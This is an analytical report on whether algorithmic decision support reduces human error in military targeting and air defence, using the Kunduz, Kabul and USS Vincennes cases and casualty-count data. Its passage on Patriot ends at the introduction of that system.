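# Does algorithmic decision support reduce human error in military command chains? The evidence and the choice of comparison

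## Command chains, decision aids and what counts as an error

A military decision support system is software that gives a person information, classifications, rankings or recommendations but formally leaves the decision to them. Armed forces have used such software since the 1970s. Early versions applied fixed rules, while newer ones use artificial intelligence (AI) to pick out vehicles in drone video, nominate targets and draft plans. All of them serve a command chain, the sequence of people and staffs who pass information from sensor operators up to commanders, and decisions and orders from commanders down to the units that act.

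Whether these systems reduce human error is disputed. Supporters point to tired and overloaded staffs who overlook or confuse things. Critics answer that the software introduces its own errors and lets a command chain make more decisions than anyone can check. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024) point out in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* that words such as "support" and "assist" presuppose that the software helps. Testing that assumption requires knowing where in the chain the software is used, what would count as an error there, and which alternative it is compared with.

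### One strike decision, step by step

US forces use the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), a manual that divides targeting into six phases, from the commander's objectives to the assessment of results. Other militaries divide the process differently, and the phases often overlap or loop back, but the tasks are much the same. *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* (2024), which the researcher Arthur Holland Michel wrote for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), has an annex on what software can do for most of these tasks. Suppose the possible target is a building that may house an enemy headquarters.

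The first step is detection. An aircraft's camera pod, a radar warning receiver or a special forces patrol picks up something of interest. An analyst can then discard the object, enter it on the no-strike list (the register of schools, hospitals, embassies and other protected places), keep investigating if it is still unidentified, or pass it on as a potential target. Software at this step scans sensor data for signatures of known types of object or for departures from the usual pattern of activity.

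Someone must then identify the object. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, distinguishes a target's physical characteristics, which are visible to the eye or a sensor, from its functional characteristics, which describe what the target does and which analysts mostly have to infer. An image can show a building's walls and roof, but analysts have to infer that it is a headquarters. Software helps by combining sources, such as using a camera feed to identify an unfamiliar radar shape on a road as a truck. It can also infer function from patterns, for example by marking the person who receives the most calls in a group of suspected fighters as its probable leader. That inference is much less reliable than recognising a truck.

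To put a building on a target list, analysts open an electronic folder on it, fill the folder with intelligence and propose the building for further work. Once the folder meets a set standard, the building moves to a list of candidate targets. Software can retrieve every report that mentions the site, rank the candidates or nominate new ones. Even ranking affects the outcome. Blanchard and Bruun (2025) note in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* that a prioritisation tool influences which potential targets its user sees and concentrates on.

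Target vetting, a check of the intelligence behind a proposed target, is optional in the US process. The commander asks intelligence agencies for it when there is a high risk that analysts have mischaracterised the target, or when the site may have both civilian and military uses. The Joint Chiefs of Staff advise against vetting everything, because that would leave the agencies less capacity for the risky cases. An unfavourable reply does not bind the commander, but is meant to make the risk and uncertainty clear. Search tools can speed the work by, for example, finding every data clip from one location within a given time window.

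Legal review takes place mainly at validation, when a board or similar body, advised by military lawyers, checks the candidate against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement (the orders that limit when and how a force may fire). The building then joins the list of approved targets or a second list of restricted targets. Trained staff choose a weapon and estimate the collateral damage (the harm to civilians and civilian property nearby). Software does much of this arithmetic. A user enters the weapon, delivery method, target type and proximity of civilians, and the program returns a score. If the folder lists the wrong occupants for the building next door, the score will be wrong too, however exact the blast model. Under the US manual, no decision to strike can rest on a number alone, and strikes that exceed a set threshold go up to the Secretary of Defense or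 the President.

At approval, the commander accepts the prioritised list of targets, with or without changes, or rejects it. Planning software can match weapons to targets, propose a course of action (a plan for which forces do what, when and in what order) and estimate how long each option would take and how many lives and how much equipment would be lost. The ICRC report cites a 2003 study in which one such tool cut a planning process from 16 hours to 20 minutes. That figure measures only speed, not whether the plans were any better.

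Before an attack, the unit that will carry it out plans the mission in detail and confirms that the location is accurate and that the target still matters to the objective. Identification continues until the weapon is launched, and software can track a moving target or alert the crew to a change. After the strike, people use software that compares imagery to help them judge whether the weapon hit, what it destroyed and whether it harmed civilians. If nobody looks for civilian harm then, an error may never be recorded, and later error statistics will be too low.

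The steps described so far are those of deliberate targeting, which can take weeks. Dynamic targeting deals with targets that appear too late to be included in the plan, and it compresses the same steps into the time available. Staff may know less about such a target before they fire on it, and a single aircraft that carries both sensors and weapons can complete nearly the whole sequence with a much shorter approval process. Software can also compress the chain. Holland Michel warns that a tool which merges several analyses into one output may leave the human only the choice to approve or refuse a finished proposal, where previously a person was involved at each step.

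### Kinds of decision aid

"AI" covers too many of these tools to be a useful label. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) argues that a criticism of one type of military system does not always apply to another, and that people debating these systems should name the one they mean. For questions of error, the useful division is between rule-based aids, image classifiers and language-model tools.

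A rule-based aid follows instructions that a programmer wrote. For example, it might calculate an aircraft's range from fuel and speed. The same input always yields the same output, and when the aid goes wrong, an engineer can usually trace the fault to an incorrect entry or to a rule that did not fit the situation. However, war creates conditions for which nobody wrote a rule, and some rule-based systems of the 1980s became impossible to maintain as their builders added rules.

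Developers train an image classifier on a large set of labelled pictures. The software builds a statistical model from them, then reports how closely a new object resembles those labelled "missile" or "tank". It can therefore handle more variety than a programmer could describe in rules. But its performance depends on how closely the training pictures resemble the battlefield, and an enemy has an incentive to reduce that resemblance. The ICRC adds that these systems are more prone to fail in ways that testers did not anticipate, and that one such failure can cascade through every later function.

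Language-model tools, which use the technology behind chatbots, generate text. Vendors advertise them for briefings, intelligence summaries and draft plans, and one American start-up has promoted a chatbot that helps choose the munition for a target. Mistakes by these tools may include a false sentence in a summary or a plan that reads well but cannot work. Either may be harder for a reader to spot than a box drawn around the wrong vehicle.

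Real products mix these types. Palantir, an American software company, sells MetaConstellation, a platform that Wood and colleagues describe as combining image recognition, text analysis, alerts triggered by user-set rules, and a box for asking questions in plain English. An error "by the system" could come from any of those parts.

Autonomous weapons, unlike decision support systems, select and attack targets without further human intervention once someone activates them. They do not need AI to do this; some definitions include landmines. Blanchard and Bruun distinguish the two by how harm arises. If an autonomous weapon mistakes a civilian for a combatant, it attacks unless something stops it, whereas the same mistake by a decision support system leads to harm only if a person believes the output and acts on it. The distinction can blur because it depends on a system's settings as much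 as its hardware. The Patriot air-defence system, for example, has a manual mode, in which the operator decides to engage, and an automatic mode, in which the system fires by itself.

### What counts as an error

"Error" covers several kinds of failure, and a tool may reduce one while worsening another. Misidentification means mistaking a person, vehicle, aircraft or building for something else. A missed threat is something hostile that the chain recognised too late or not at all. An unworkable plan is a course of action that the force cannot carry out, even if its beliefs about the enemy are correct. The Joint Chiefs of Staff give the example of a weapon that would neutralise the target, but that the force has no authority to use in the country where the target is located.

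A lawful decision based on false information is harder to classify. International humanitarian law, as the ICRC summarises it, requires commanders to take all feasible precautions against civilian harm and to base their decisions on information from all available sources. A commander can do both and still approve a strike on a building because its target folder is wrong. The decision is then mistaken but not necessarily unlawful, and the fault lies further down the chain. Researchers can also count such a strike twice, as an analyst's misidentification and as a commander's wrong approval, unless they decide in advance at which step to record the error.

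A bad outcome from a sound decision does not belong in a count of errors. The U.S. Air Force manual calls targeting "inherently estimative and anticipatory", and uncertainty remains after the best analysis. A weapon may malfunction, or a family may walk into the street after the last check. Any resulting deaths belong in an account of harm, but they do not show that someone decided badly on what could be known at the time. A count based on outcomes alone will also miss careless approvals that happen to hurt nobody.

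Where the task is to sort threats from non-threats, mistakes fall into two classes. A false positive treats a harmless object as a threat; a false negative passes over a real one. Many classifiers return a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which the score triggers an alert. A lower threshold catches more real threats and raises more false alarms, so a claim that a tool has "fewer errors" means little until one knows which class shrank. The denominator matters as well:

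- false positive rate = false positives ÷ all objects that are in fact harmless
- false negative rate = false negatives ÷ all objects that are in fact threats
- share of alerts that are wrong = false positives ÷ all alerts

When real targets are rare, a tool with a low false positive rate can still produce a list of mostly wrong entries, because it has so many harmless objects to mislabel. False negatives are hard to count, since a threat that nobody noticed may leave no trace in the files.

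The error rate is the number of wrong decisions divided by all decisions of that kind. The error count is the number of wrong decisions in a given period. A single formula connects them:

error count = error rate × number of decisions

The count therefore rises whenever the number of decisions grows by a larger factor than the rate falls. Tempo, the number of decisions that a chain makes in a given time, may also affect the rate, because time pressure can prevent people from analysing the information they have. The rate also depends on what "decisions of that kind" covers. An error rate per nominated target differs from an error rate per strike, because reviewers reject some nominations before anyone fires.

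Automation bias and algorithm aversion complicate all of these measures. Automation bias is relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants, either by acting on wrong advice or by missing something the machine did not flag. Blanchard and Bruun quote a definition in which people trust automated outputs over their own "critical deliberative skills", and the ICRC adds that the danger is greatest when the output fits what the user already expected. Algorithm aversion is the opposite, rejecting a machine's advice when following it would have given a better result. Neither can be identified only from how often people agree with the machine, because an officer who accepts every recommendation shows no bias if every recommendation is right. Identifying either one requires some independent knowledge of the correct answer.

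### What to compare the system with

A baseline is what a machine-supported process is compared with. A fair comparison uses the same type of decision and the same definition of error on both sides. Several baselines can meet these conditions, and the choice among them can reverse the conclusion about whether the machine-supported process is better.

- **The average unaided human.** One person of ordinary skill does the task without the tool. Claims that software is more consistent than people, or immune to fatigue and stress, usually have this person in mind.
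- **The best human team.** Targeting is meant to be a group effort in which intelligence staff, operators, planners and lawyers correct one another. A well-staffed and experienced team is a much harder rival than a lone analyst.
- **The existing process with its older tools.** Few modern command chains work with pencil and paper. Even a human-only chain, one without the system under test, may use radios, databases and older software such as a collateral damage calculator, so this comparison isolates what the new tool adds.
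- **The machine alone.** Here the software's output stands with no human correction. The result reveals whether the people in the loop remove errors or introduce them.
- **Humans given more time.** Faster decisions are among the main reasons why militaries buy these systems, but a slower pace is sometimes an option. The ICRC, citing US Army guidance from 2016, describes "tactical patience", a deliberate reduction in tempo, as a recognised way to reduce civilian casualties.
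- **Not acting.** A commander can refuse a target, ask for more surveillance or accept that an objective will go unmet in this cycle. Holding fire rules out a mistaken strike, at the price of leaving a real threat in place.

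## Human error without AI in the Kunduz and Kabul strikes

Arguments for decision support usually start with the mistakes people make without it. Official inquiries into two American air strikes in Afghanistan, the attack on a hospital in Kunduz in October 2015 and the drone strike on an aid worker's car in Kabul in August 2021, show how such mistakes build up. The crews and staffs had sensors, databases and radios, but according to published accounts, people chose both targets without software recommendations.

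### Kunduz, October 2015

The Taliban seized Kunduz, a city of 300,000 in northern Afghanistan, on 28 September 2015. US special forces and Afghan troops fought their way back in and held the police chief's compound. By the night of 2 October they had been fighting for almost four days with little rest. That night an Afghan unit planned to clear a second compound, an Afghan intelligence service site that the ground force believed the Taliban held. An AC-130U gunship, a transport aircraft fitted with cannon, was overhead in support. It destroyed a trauma hospital belonging to the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF, or Doctors Without Borders). U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *Investigation Report of the Airstrike on the Medecins Sans Frontieres* (2016) reconstructs the night from interviews and the gunship crew's recordings.

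MSF had sent the hospital's coordinates to several headquarters as the fighting grew worse, and at least 35 people had received them by email. The hospital had also been on the military's no-strike list for a year. The gunship's crew had none of this information. They took off 69 minutes early because troops on the ground needed help, so they missed their briefing and carried no charts of protected sites. A staff officer emailed a file with the hospital's location to the aircraft at 18:47, but it had not arrived when the aircraft's data link failed at 21:09. Nobody at headquarters checked that the crew had received the file, and nobody radioed the coordinates to them.

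The air controller, a soldier who directs aircraft by radio, gave the crew the coordinates of the intelligence compound. The pilot was keeping his distance because of a threat from the ground. This made the sensors less accurate, and the coordinates took the camera to an open field. The camera operator searched nearby and found a large complex about 300 metres away, which was the hospital. The navigator asked whether it was the right place, and 15 seconds later the controller answered that it was. He was relaying information from Afghan colleagues that had reached him through the American ground commander. Nobody on the ground could see the building, and they could not check it against a map because the navigator had not read out its coordinates. When the crew reported nine men in the compound, the controller immediately replied that the Taliban controlled it and that the men were therefore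 hostile.

The crew then came close to catching the mistake. The aircraft moved directly over the city, where its sensors worked better, and the camera operator entered the original coordinates again. This time the camera pointed at the real target, a different building that he thought might be a prison. He asked his colleagues to be completely sure before they declared anyone hostile. The navigator replied "Copy", and the pilot did not respond. Although the coordinates now led to the building, the navigator told the controller that they led to an open field and asked for a description of the target instead.

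The description was of an outer wall, several buildings and an arched gate on the north side, which would fit much of urban Afghanistan. The hospital had a covered entrance on its north side, while the real target had a vehicle gate only on the south. From then on, the crew relied on the description and disregarded the coordinates. One of them later wrote that they had known "with 100% certainty" that they were looking at the right compound. Psychologists call this confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence that fits existing beliefs.

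The order to fire had a separate flaw. The ground commander said afterwards that he had heard gunfire and believed that the Afghan unit's convoy was pinned down near its objective. The convoy was about 9 kilometres from there, beside the airfield, and was not under attack. The gunship's crew knew this because they had been tracking it. The rules of engagement allowed the commander to fire in defence of his Afghan partners. The investigators found his account implausible and concluded that he had wilfully broken those rules by using the gunship to clear his partners' way. The controller had used phrases such as "soften the target", which puzzled the crew. They asked several times what he meant but fired anyway.

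At 02:07 the crew radioed the coordinates they were about to hit. Staff at the headquarters that received the message did not acknowledge it or plot the position. Staff at a second headquarters had a drone watching a prison in the south of the city because they thought the prison was the Afghan unit's target. The gunship crew opened fire at 02:08 and fired 211 rounds in half an hour before the order to stop reached them, although MSF staff were telephoning American officers by 02:19. The investigators counted at least 30 deaths.

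The Kunduz strike therefore involved two errors. The crew misidentified a building, and the commander ordered a strike that his authority did not cover. The second error would have remained even if the crew had hit the intended compound, so a better image classifier would not have prevented it. U.S. Central Command's *CENTCOM releases investigation into airstrike on Doctors Without Borders trauma center* (2016) attributes the strike to unintentional human errors compounded by process and equipment failures, with fatigue and high tempo contributing. That description fits the crew's error better than the commander's. Lack of time does not explain much, since the crew watched the hospital for 68 minutes before firing.

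After the Kunduz strike, commanders retrained more than 9,000 people, and aircraft now take off with the no-strike list already loaded. The preloaded list is an ordinary database, and it might have been enough to save the hospital. Anyone who claims that an AI tool would have prevented the strike should compare it with this repaired process, because the 2015 process was not working as intended.

### Kabul, August 2021

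Much less is public about the Kabul strike. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, led a review that included interviews with 29 people, but his full report is classified, according to Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021). The New York Times had to sue for 66 pages of an earlier military investigation and received them with redactions, according to JURIST's *New York Times releases redacted US military report* (2023). Most of what is known about the decision comes from Said's briefing to reporters.

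On 29 August 2021, American forces were two days from the end of their evacuation, and a bomber had attacked Kabul airport three days earlier. A team in Qatar was looking for the next attack. Janes' *USAF inspector general recommends airstrike procedure changes* calls the team an over-the-horizon strike cell. The team picked out a white Toyota Corolla and watched its driver, Zemari Ahmadi, for eight hours. Ahmadi worked for an American aid organisation. A missile then killed him and nine other civilians. Seven of the ten were children.

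Ahmadi had stopped at a place that the team associated with Islamic State, where someone exchanged a computer bag. Said explained, in remarks reported by Air & Space Forces Magazine, that the airport bomber had used such a bag, so the exchange "wasn't lost on people". Analysts also mistook Ahmadi's water containers for explosives. Many harmless people carry computer bags or containers, so either is weak evidence against a driver picked at random. But the team already suspected Ahmadi, so each seemed to mean more to them and strengthened their suspicion.

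Said attributed the strike to a combination of execution errors, confirmation bias and communication breakdowns. He thought that the intelligence had probably been sound and that the failure lay in matching reports of a threat to a particular place. The team was following several vehicles and several possible plots, and had no sources on the ground to correct the match. Kaufman and Liebermann report in *Air Force review of Kabul strike that killed 10 civilians* that the review also found evidence, which the team had missed, that children were at the site two minutes before the launch.

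Time pressure was a larger factor in Kabul than in Kunduz. Coffee or Die's *‘Evidence of a Child’ Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike* quotes Said telling reporters that he had spent weeks on data that the team had to digest "in a matter of hours". He also knew that children had died there, and a reviewer looking for a child in a video is more likely to find one than an analyst looking for a bomb. The team could have seen the evidence it missed, but a tool would have had to point it out among everything else on the screen within two minutes.

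### The argument for machines

People who draw hope from such cases propose different kinds of machine. In *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), the roboticist Ronald Arkin argued for autonomous weapons on the grounds that a robot need not share the failings that lead soldiers to kill unlawfully. He reasoned that a robot has no life to protect, so it can wait for certainty before firing, and that it does not become frightened or angry. Engineers also need not build in the human habit of fitting new information to an expected story, which Arkin linked to the USS Vincennes shooting down an airliner. He thought robots might one day obey the laws of war more reliably than people do, though not perfectly.

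Little of this carries over to decision support, because the person who receives a recommendation can still be tired, afraid or attached to a first impression. Arkin's "need not" also concerns what engineers could build, rather than a measured error rate. A machine without emotions would still make a mistake if it received the wrong coordinates or had learned to associate water containers with bombs.

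In 2018 the United States submitted a working paper, *Humanitarian Benefits of Emerging Technologies in the Area of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, to the UN talks on such weapons in Geneva. Its examples include both autonomous weapons, such as munitions that disarm themselves and systems that select and engage targets, and decision support, such as software that makes commanders more aware of civilians or better predicts the effects of an attack. The United States also argued that robots could reduce the need to fire immediately in self-defence. It opposed a new treaty against autonomous weapons and wrote the paper for negotiations, so the paper is better evidence of what the technology might do than of what it had done.

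Larry Lewis's work is the most relevant to command chains. Lewis is an analyst at CNA, an American research organisation that works for the US military, and he has spent years studying how operations come to harm civilians. He separates cases in which forces mistake civilians for combatants from those in which they attack a genuine target without realising that civilians are nearby. In *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2022), he and Andrew Ilachinski asked which of these failures software could interrupt. They proposed tools that would:

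- alert the team when civilians move into the area of a planned strike;
- detect that the scene has changed since staff estimated the collateral damage;
- warn that someone may have confused one object or location with another;
- recognise protected symbols, such as a red cross.

These proposals are specific enough to test against the two strikes. An alert about civilians might have detected the child in Kabul. A mismatch warning addresses the central mistake in Kunduz, where the guns were aimed at a different building from the one at the coordinates. Symbol recognition would have helped less there. MSF had put two of its flags on the roof, but the hospital had no red cross or red crescent, so the software would have needed to recognize the charity's own emblem at night. None of the four tools would have stopped a commander who was willing to exceed his authority.

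A correct warning also helps only if someone acts on it. The camera operator over Kunduz gave the same warning that a mismatch detector would give, but his colleagues answered "Copy" and let it pass. They might have found a software alert harder to ignore, particularly if it also went to headquarters, or they might have acknowledged it and still not acted.

Some military ethicists doubt that the tools would make soldiers more careful. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues set out the main grounds for doubt in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* One is a responsibility gap, in which soldiers have less reason to prevent a bad outcome the more easily they can blame a machine for it. A related idea is moral buffering, in which people hand a decision to a system, often without realising it, to protect themselves from guilt. Sceptics also fear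 automation bias and, over a longer period, what the philosopher Shannon Vallor calls "moral deskilling". If people keep their judgement through practice, those who delegate it for years may lack it when the software has no answer.

Neither these objections nor Arkin's argument can settle the matter, because they only describe how harm could arise or be avoided. The human-only chain also had a responsibility gap. In Kunduz the crew relied on the ground commander, who relied on a description from Afghan partners that reached him through an interpreter. A tool could widen that gap, or narrow it by recording who knew what. Dobos and colleagues add that optimists and pessimists both assume soldiers will pay attention to the software. In their test with 81 Australian officer cadets, labels that imitated an AI system's had no statistically significant effect on decisions to shoot.

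### The disputed human error rate

Kunduz and Kabul are well known because they went wrong, so they can show how errors happen but not how often. Said himself advised against extrapolating from what he called a "very unique" strike. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* argued instead that his findings raised questions about the methods of the whole drone programme. Settling that disagreement would require knowing how many strikes there were and how many hit the wrong people.

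The US-led coalition against Islamic State acknowledged civilian deaths in 89 of its more than 14,000 air strikes in Iraq, or about one in 157. The journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal checked this figure for *The Uncounted*, published in the New York Times Magazine in November 2017. They visited the sites of nearly 150 strikes in northern Iraq, interviewed survivors and officials, and made a systematic count in three areas that Islamic State had held. One in five of the coalition strikes they identified had killed civilians, 31 times the official rate.

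Part of the gap comes from how each side investigated. The coalition relied heavily on its own records and on aerial video, which cannot show who is under a collapsed roof, and its investigators seldom visited the site or spoke to witnesses. They could also dismiss an allegation if they found no matching strike in their logs. A deeper problem is that a misidentification carries over into the records. A crew that kills a family in the belief that they are fighters reports dead fighters, and the strike is recorded as a success unless someone outside the chain objects.

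The Kabul strike could easily have remained on record as a success. Military analysts reported within minutes that civilians might have died, and within three hours they assessed that at least three children had, according to New York Times reporting that Truthout quotes. Officials nevertheless said publicly that there were "no indications" of civilian harm. Reporters from two newspapers then found that the car had probably carried water, as Michigan Public's *Reports* (2021) describes, and on 17 September the head of US Central Command called the strike a "tragic mistake". Few strikes in rural Afghanistan or Iraq attracted that kind of attention. The number of dead at Kunduz is unsettled even after more than 65 witness interviews. U.S. Central Command's *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan* notes that MSF later raised its count to 42, and that the US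 government relied mainly on MSF's estimates without verifying them.

Sampling differences also explain some of the gap in Iraq. Khan and Gopal worked in towns and city districts, where a bomb is more likely to kill a civilian than in open desert, so one in five is not a rate for the whole campaign. But sampling cannot plausibly explain the whole gap. If one in five strikes in such places killed civilians and no strike elsewhere in Iraq did, the official rate of one in 157 would be right only if such places received about 3 per cent of all strikes. That is hard to believe of a campaign that included the battle for Mosul. The true rate was probably well above one in 157 and may have been below one in five.

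Neither figure is strictly an error rate, since some of the strikes that killed civilians were lawful attacks on the intended target. Khan and Gopal found no discernible Islamic State target near the sites of about half the strikes that had killed civilians. That suggests many targets were misidentified, though a fighter or a vehicle might have left before the reporters arrived.

An undercounted baseline distorts any later comparison with a machine-supported process. Suppose that 200 of every 1,000 strikes kill civilians and that a new tool cuts the number to 100. If investigators recorded 120 of the original 200 cases but now record all 100, recorded cases will fall by one sixth, although actual cases fell by half. If they recorded only 6 cases before and record 50 now, recorded cases will rise more than eightfold. Undercounting can also favour the tool, because a command chain that strikes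 faster and investigates less will record fewer mistakes even if it makes just as many.

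## Two air-defence failures, USS Vincennes in 1988 and Patriot in 2003

The American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf on 3 July 1988, killing all 290 people on board. Unlike the crews and staffs in the Kunduz and Kabul strikes, the ship's crew worked with a combat system that recorded the radar's measurements each second and many of the operators' button presses. That record makes it possible to separate the machine's part in the error from the crew's.

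Fifteen years later, during the invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot crews shot down two allied aircraft. Patriot's software had misclassified the aircraft, and the crews did not correct the mistake. The failure on the Vincennes was mostly the opposite, because the radar data were right and the crew believed something else, although the ship's equipment also helped to mislead them.

### Seven minutes on the Vincennes

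The ship's combat system, Aegis, links a long-range radar to computers, displays and missiles. It can follow many aircraft at once, but on that day the captain, Will Rogers, decided whether to fire. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) contains his findings and comments from two superiors, General George Crist of US Central Command and Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

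Rogers's ship and the frigate USS Elmer Montgomery were already firing at Iranian gunboats. Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, an airfield shared by military and civilian aircraft, and intelligence had warned of an attack over the 4 July weekend. Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus bound for Dubai, took off from there at 06:47 UTC, 27 minutes after the most recent scheduled airline departure. During the next few minutes, one of the Vincennes's guns jammed, and the ship turned hard at 30 knots to bring another to bear. Books and loose equipment fell from the desks in the combat information centre, the room where the crew ran the battle.

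The airliner carried a transponder, a device that answers radio queries with a code. It was replying in Mode III, which civilian and military aircraft both use, not in Mode II, which is for military aircraft. The table compares the data Aegis recorded with what the crew believed or reported. Distances are in nautical miles.

| Time (UTC) | What Aegis recorded | What the crew believed or reported |
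|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 900 ft, 47 miles away, Mode III code 6760 | An operator labels the aircraft "unknown assumed enemy" |
| 06:50 | 6,160 ft, 34 miles, Mode III only | An operator reports Mode II code 1100 and a possible F-14; a colleague tags the aircraft as an F-14 on the large screen |
| 06:51 | 7,000 ft, 29 miles | The ship tells its headquarters that an Iranian F-14 is closing; one officer calls out that it may be a commercial aircraft |
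| 06:52 | 9,000 to 10,000 ft, 20 miles, climbing | Some operators later recall that it had begun to descend |
| 06:53 | 11,230 ft, 16 miles, 371 knots | Rogers hears correct altitudes until about 06:53:45, then reports of a descent |
| 06:54 | 12,370 ft, 12 miles, 380 knots | One operator recalls 7,800 ft, 445 knots and descending; Rogers turns the firing key at 06:54:05 |

Two missiles left the ship 17 seconds after Rogers turned the key. They hit the airliner, which had been climbing since take-off, at 13,500 feet, inside its assigned air corridor.

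The F-14 label came from another aircraft's transponder reply, a Mode II code of 1100, which the crew's intelligence linked to Iranian F-14s. The operator responsible for identification had a separate console that displayed replies Aegis had not necessarily matched to a particular aircraft. When he selected the airliner just after take-off, the console picked up replies from the area around Bandar Abbas. The symbol on his screen moved with the airliner, but the area the console was monitoring stayed fixed until someone moved it by hand, and he left it there for almost 90 seconds. Fogarty thought that a military aircraft on the ground had probably replied, and that unusual atmospheric conditions had carried its signal to the ship. Aegis never attached a Mode II reply to the airliner in its main data.

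Nobody found an equivalent explanation for the reported descent. The report came mainly from a petty officer who coordinated tactical information. He called out the aircraft's range and altitude whenever there was a gap on the internal voice network, and eventually shouted them. His own console showed a steady climb. Fogarty suggested that he might have read out only the range, which was falling, and that listeners mistook it for altitude, or that he had confused the two figures himself. Navy medical specialists suspected "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress unconsciously distort new information to fit the story they expect. This is much like the confirmation bias in Kunduz and Kabul.

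Some of the testimony is also unreliable about what people saw before they fired. Several operators remembered an altitude of about 7,800 feet, but Aegis recorded a figure close to that only about half a minute after the missiles hit, when the wreckage was falling towards the sea.

Rogers relied on an experienced air-warfare officer who sat beside him and passed the reports on as fact. That officer could have checked the altitude on his console, but he later told the inquiry that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people". Only one officer suggested that the aircraft might be a commercial flight, and he had little more effect than the camera operator over Kunduz. Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him, and the engagement went on.

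Fogarty's superiors disagreed about how much these mistakes mattered. Crist thought the last report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal, while Crowe thought it unlikely to have been decisive. Crowe argued that even without the F-14 label, the aircraft would have remained an assumed enemy and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. It had left a military airfield during a battle, was heading straight for the ship and did not answer repeated warnings, and Rogers had less than five minutes from first hearing of it. If Crowe was right, correcting the F-14 label and the descent report might not have saved the airliner. The regional order to label every aircraft coming from Iran as an assumed enemy would have needed correcting too, and Crist had it changed.

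### Whether Aegis "correctly identified" the airliner

The view that the Vincennes crew failed and the ship's Aegis system did not dates from the inquiry, when Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported from leaked findings that sailors under pressure had misread the radar data. Later papers make stronger claims. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) states that Aegis identified the aircraft as a civilian one that was climbing after take-off. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), which is mainly about a survey experiment with military cadets, states that the system "correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner" and adds that the crew rejected this output. It presents the case as an example of the harm that algorithm aversion can do.

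The US Department of Defense inquiry does not support that account. Crowe wrote that the Navy had never advertised Aegis as able to identify the type of aircraft it was tracking, and that this still required human judgement. The ship's radar operators could not tell how large a contact was. One rule in the system could automatically label an aircraft an assumed enemy, but only if it was flying faster than 1,150 knots, about three times the airliner's speed. An operator had entered the airliner's label, "unknown assumed enemy". Three minutes later another operator added the F-14 tag, so the large screen was by then displaying the crew's own mistake.

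Aegis correctly recorded a climbing aircraft with a Mode III code, which was compatible with an airliner but did not prove that it was one. A military aircraft can use Mode III, and an attacker might use it as a disguise. The climb was better evidence, and Fogarty listed altitude among the most useful signs that an aircraft meant no harm. But Crowe pointed out that an aircraft at 13,000 feet and nine miles was still low enough to attack the ship in the distance that remained. Someone had to combine the evidence to conclude that the aircraft was civilian, and neither the software nor the crew did so.

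Aegis did not identify what kind of aircraft this was, so the crew had no machine advice on that question to reject, and "algorithm aversion" is the wrong name for what happened. The crew overlooked an accurate altitude reading in favour of what their colleagues were saying. They also accepted a misleading transponder reading from their equipment without checking which aircraft had sent it, which is closer to automation bias.

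The design of the displays made both mistakes easier. Rogers and his senior officers worked mainly from four large screens, which could show an aircraft's position, course, speed and label but not its current altitude. For altitude they had to look down at a small text read-out on a console, where it was one of about a dozen figures. Rogers did not normally use his own read-out, because he thought his operators were better trained to interpret it. The large screens also did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and Crowe recommended that the Navy look into adding this.

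The map on the screens was misleading in a smaller way, because it drew the airliner's 20-mile-wide corridor as a single line. Flight 655 was well within the corridor, a little over three miles from the centre, but Rogers took this deviation as evidence that it was not a commercial flight, because those he had seen kept close to the middle.

Track numbers may have been another source of confusion. The Vincennes first gave the airliner the number 4474, then adopted the number 4131 from the frigate USS Sides. Minutes later, a British ship on the same data network used 4474 for a friendly aircraft more than 100 miles away, and an operator on the Vincennes briefly selected that track. The friendly aircraft was flying at 448 knots. Two members of the crew remembered the airliner flying at 445 and 450 knots, but it never exceeded about 385. Fogarty found that the network had not confused the two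 aircraft, and the similar speeds may be a coincidence.

The crew also seemed to have trouble with the controls. The officer coordinating air defence, who was new to the position, repeatedly pressed "engage" while his console was prompting him to select a weapon. A colleague pressed the button to request a guidance radar more than 20 times before the officer completed the steps that allowed the request to go through.

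Fogarty nevertheless rated the system's performance as excellent. He added that if Rogers had relied on its data alone, he "might not have engaged". This comparison, with a captain who reads the system's data himself, favours the system, but it assumes that the captain has time to look. Rogers had under four minutes between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire, and he spent most of that time on the gunboats, which he considered the more urgent threat.

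At the press conference on the findings, Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci promised changes to the displays and psychological testing for Aegis operators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. Fogarty had asked for research on how stress affects people aboard Aegis ships, and Crist wanted battle simulations to measure it. The Navy pursued these questions in its Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) programme, which included work on displays for command teams. The natural baseline for such a display is a crew using the older consoles. An improvement over that baseline shows that one machine supports people better than another, but does not show how either compares with a human-only chain.

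### Patriot in Iraq, 2003

Patriot is a ground-based system that defends against aircraft and missiles. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* describes a radar that detects and identifies objects and a computer station that manages the response. A launched missile flies towards an intercept point the computer has calculated, receives corrections by radio, and tracks the target with its own radar as it gets close. The manufacturer, Raytheon, described these operations as automated, with a human able to override them.

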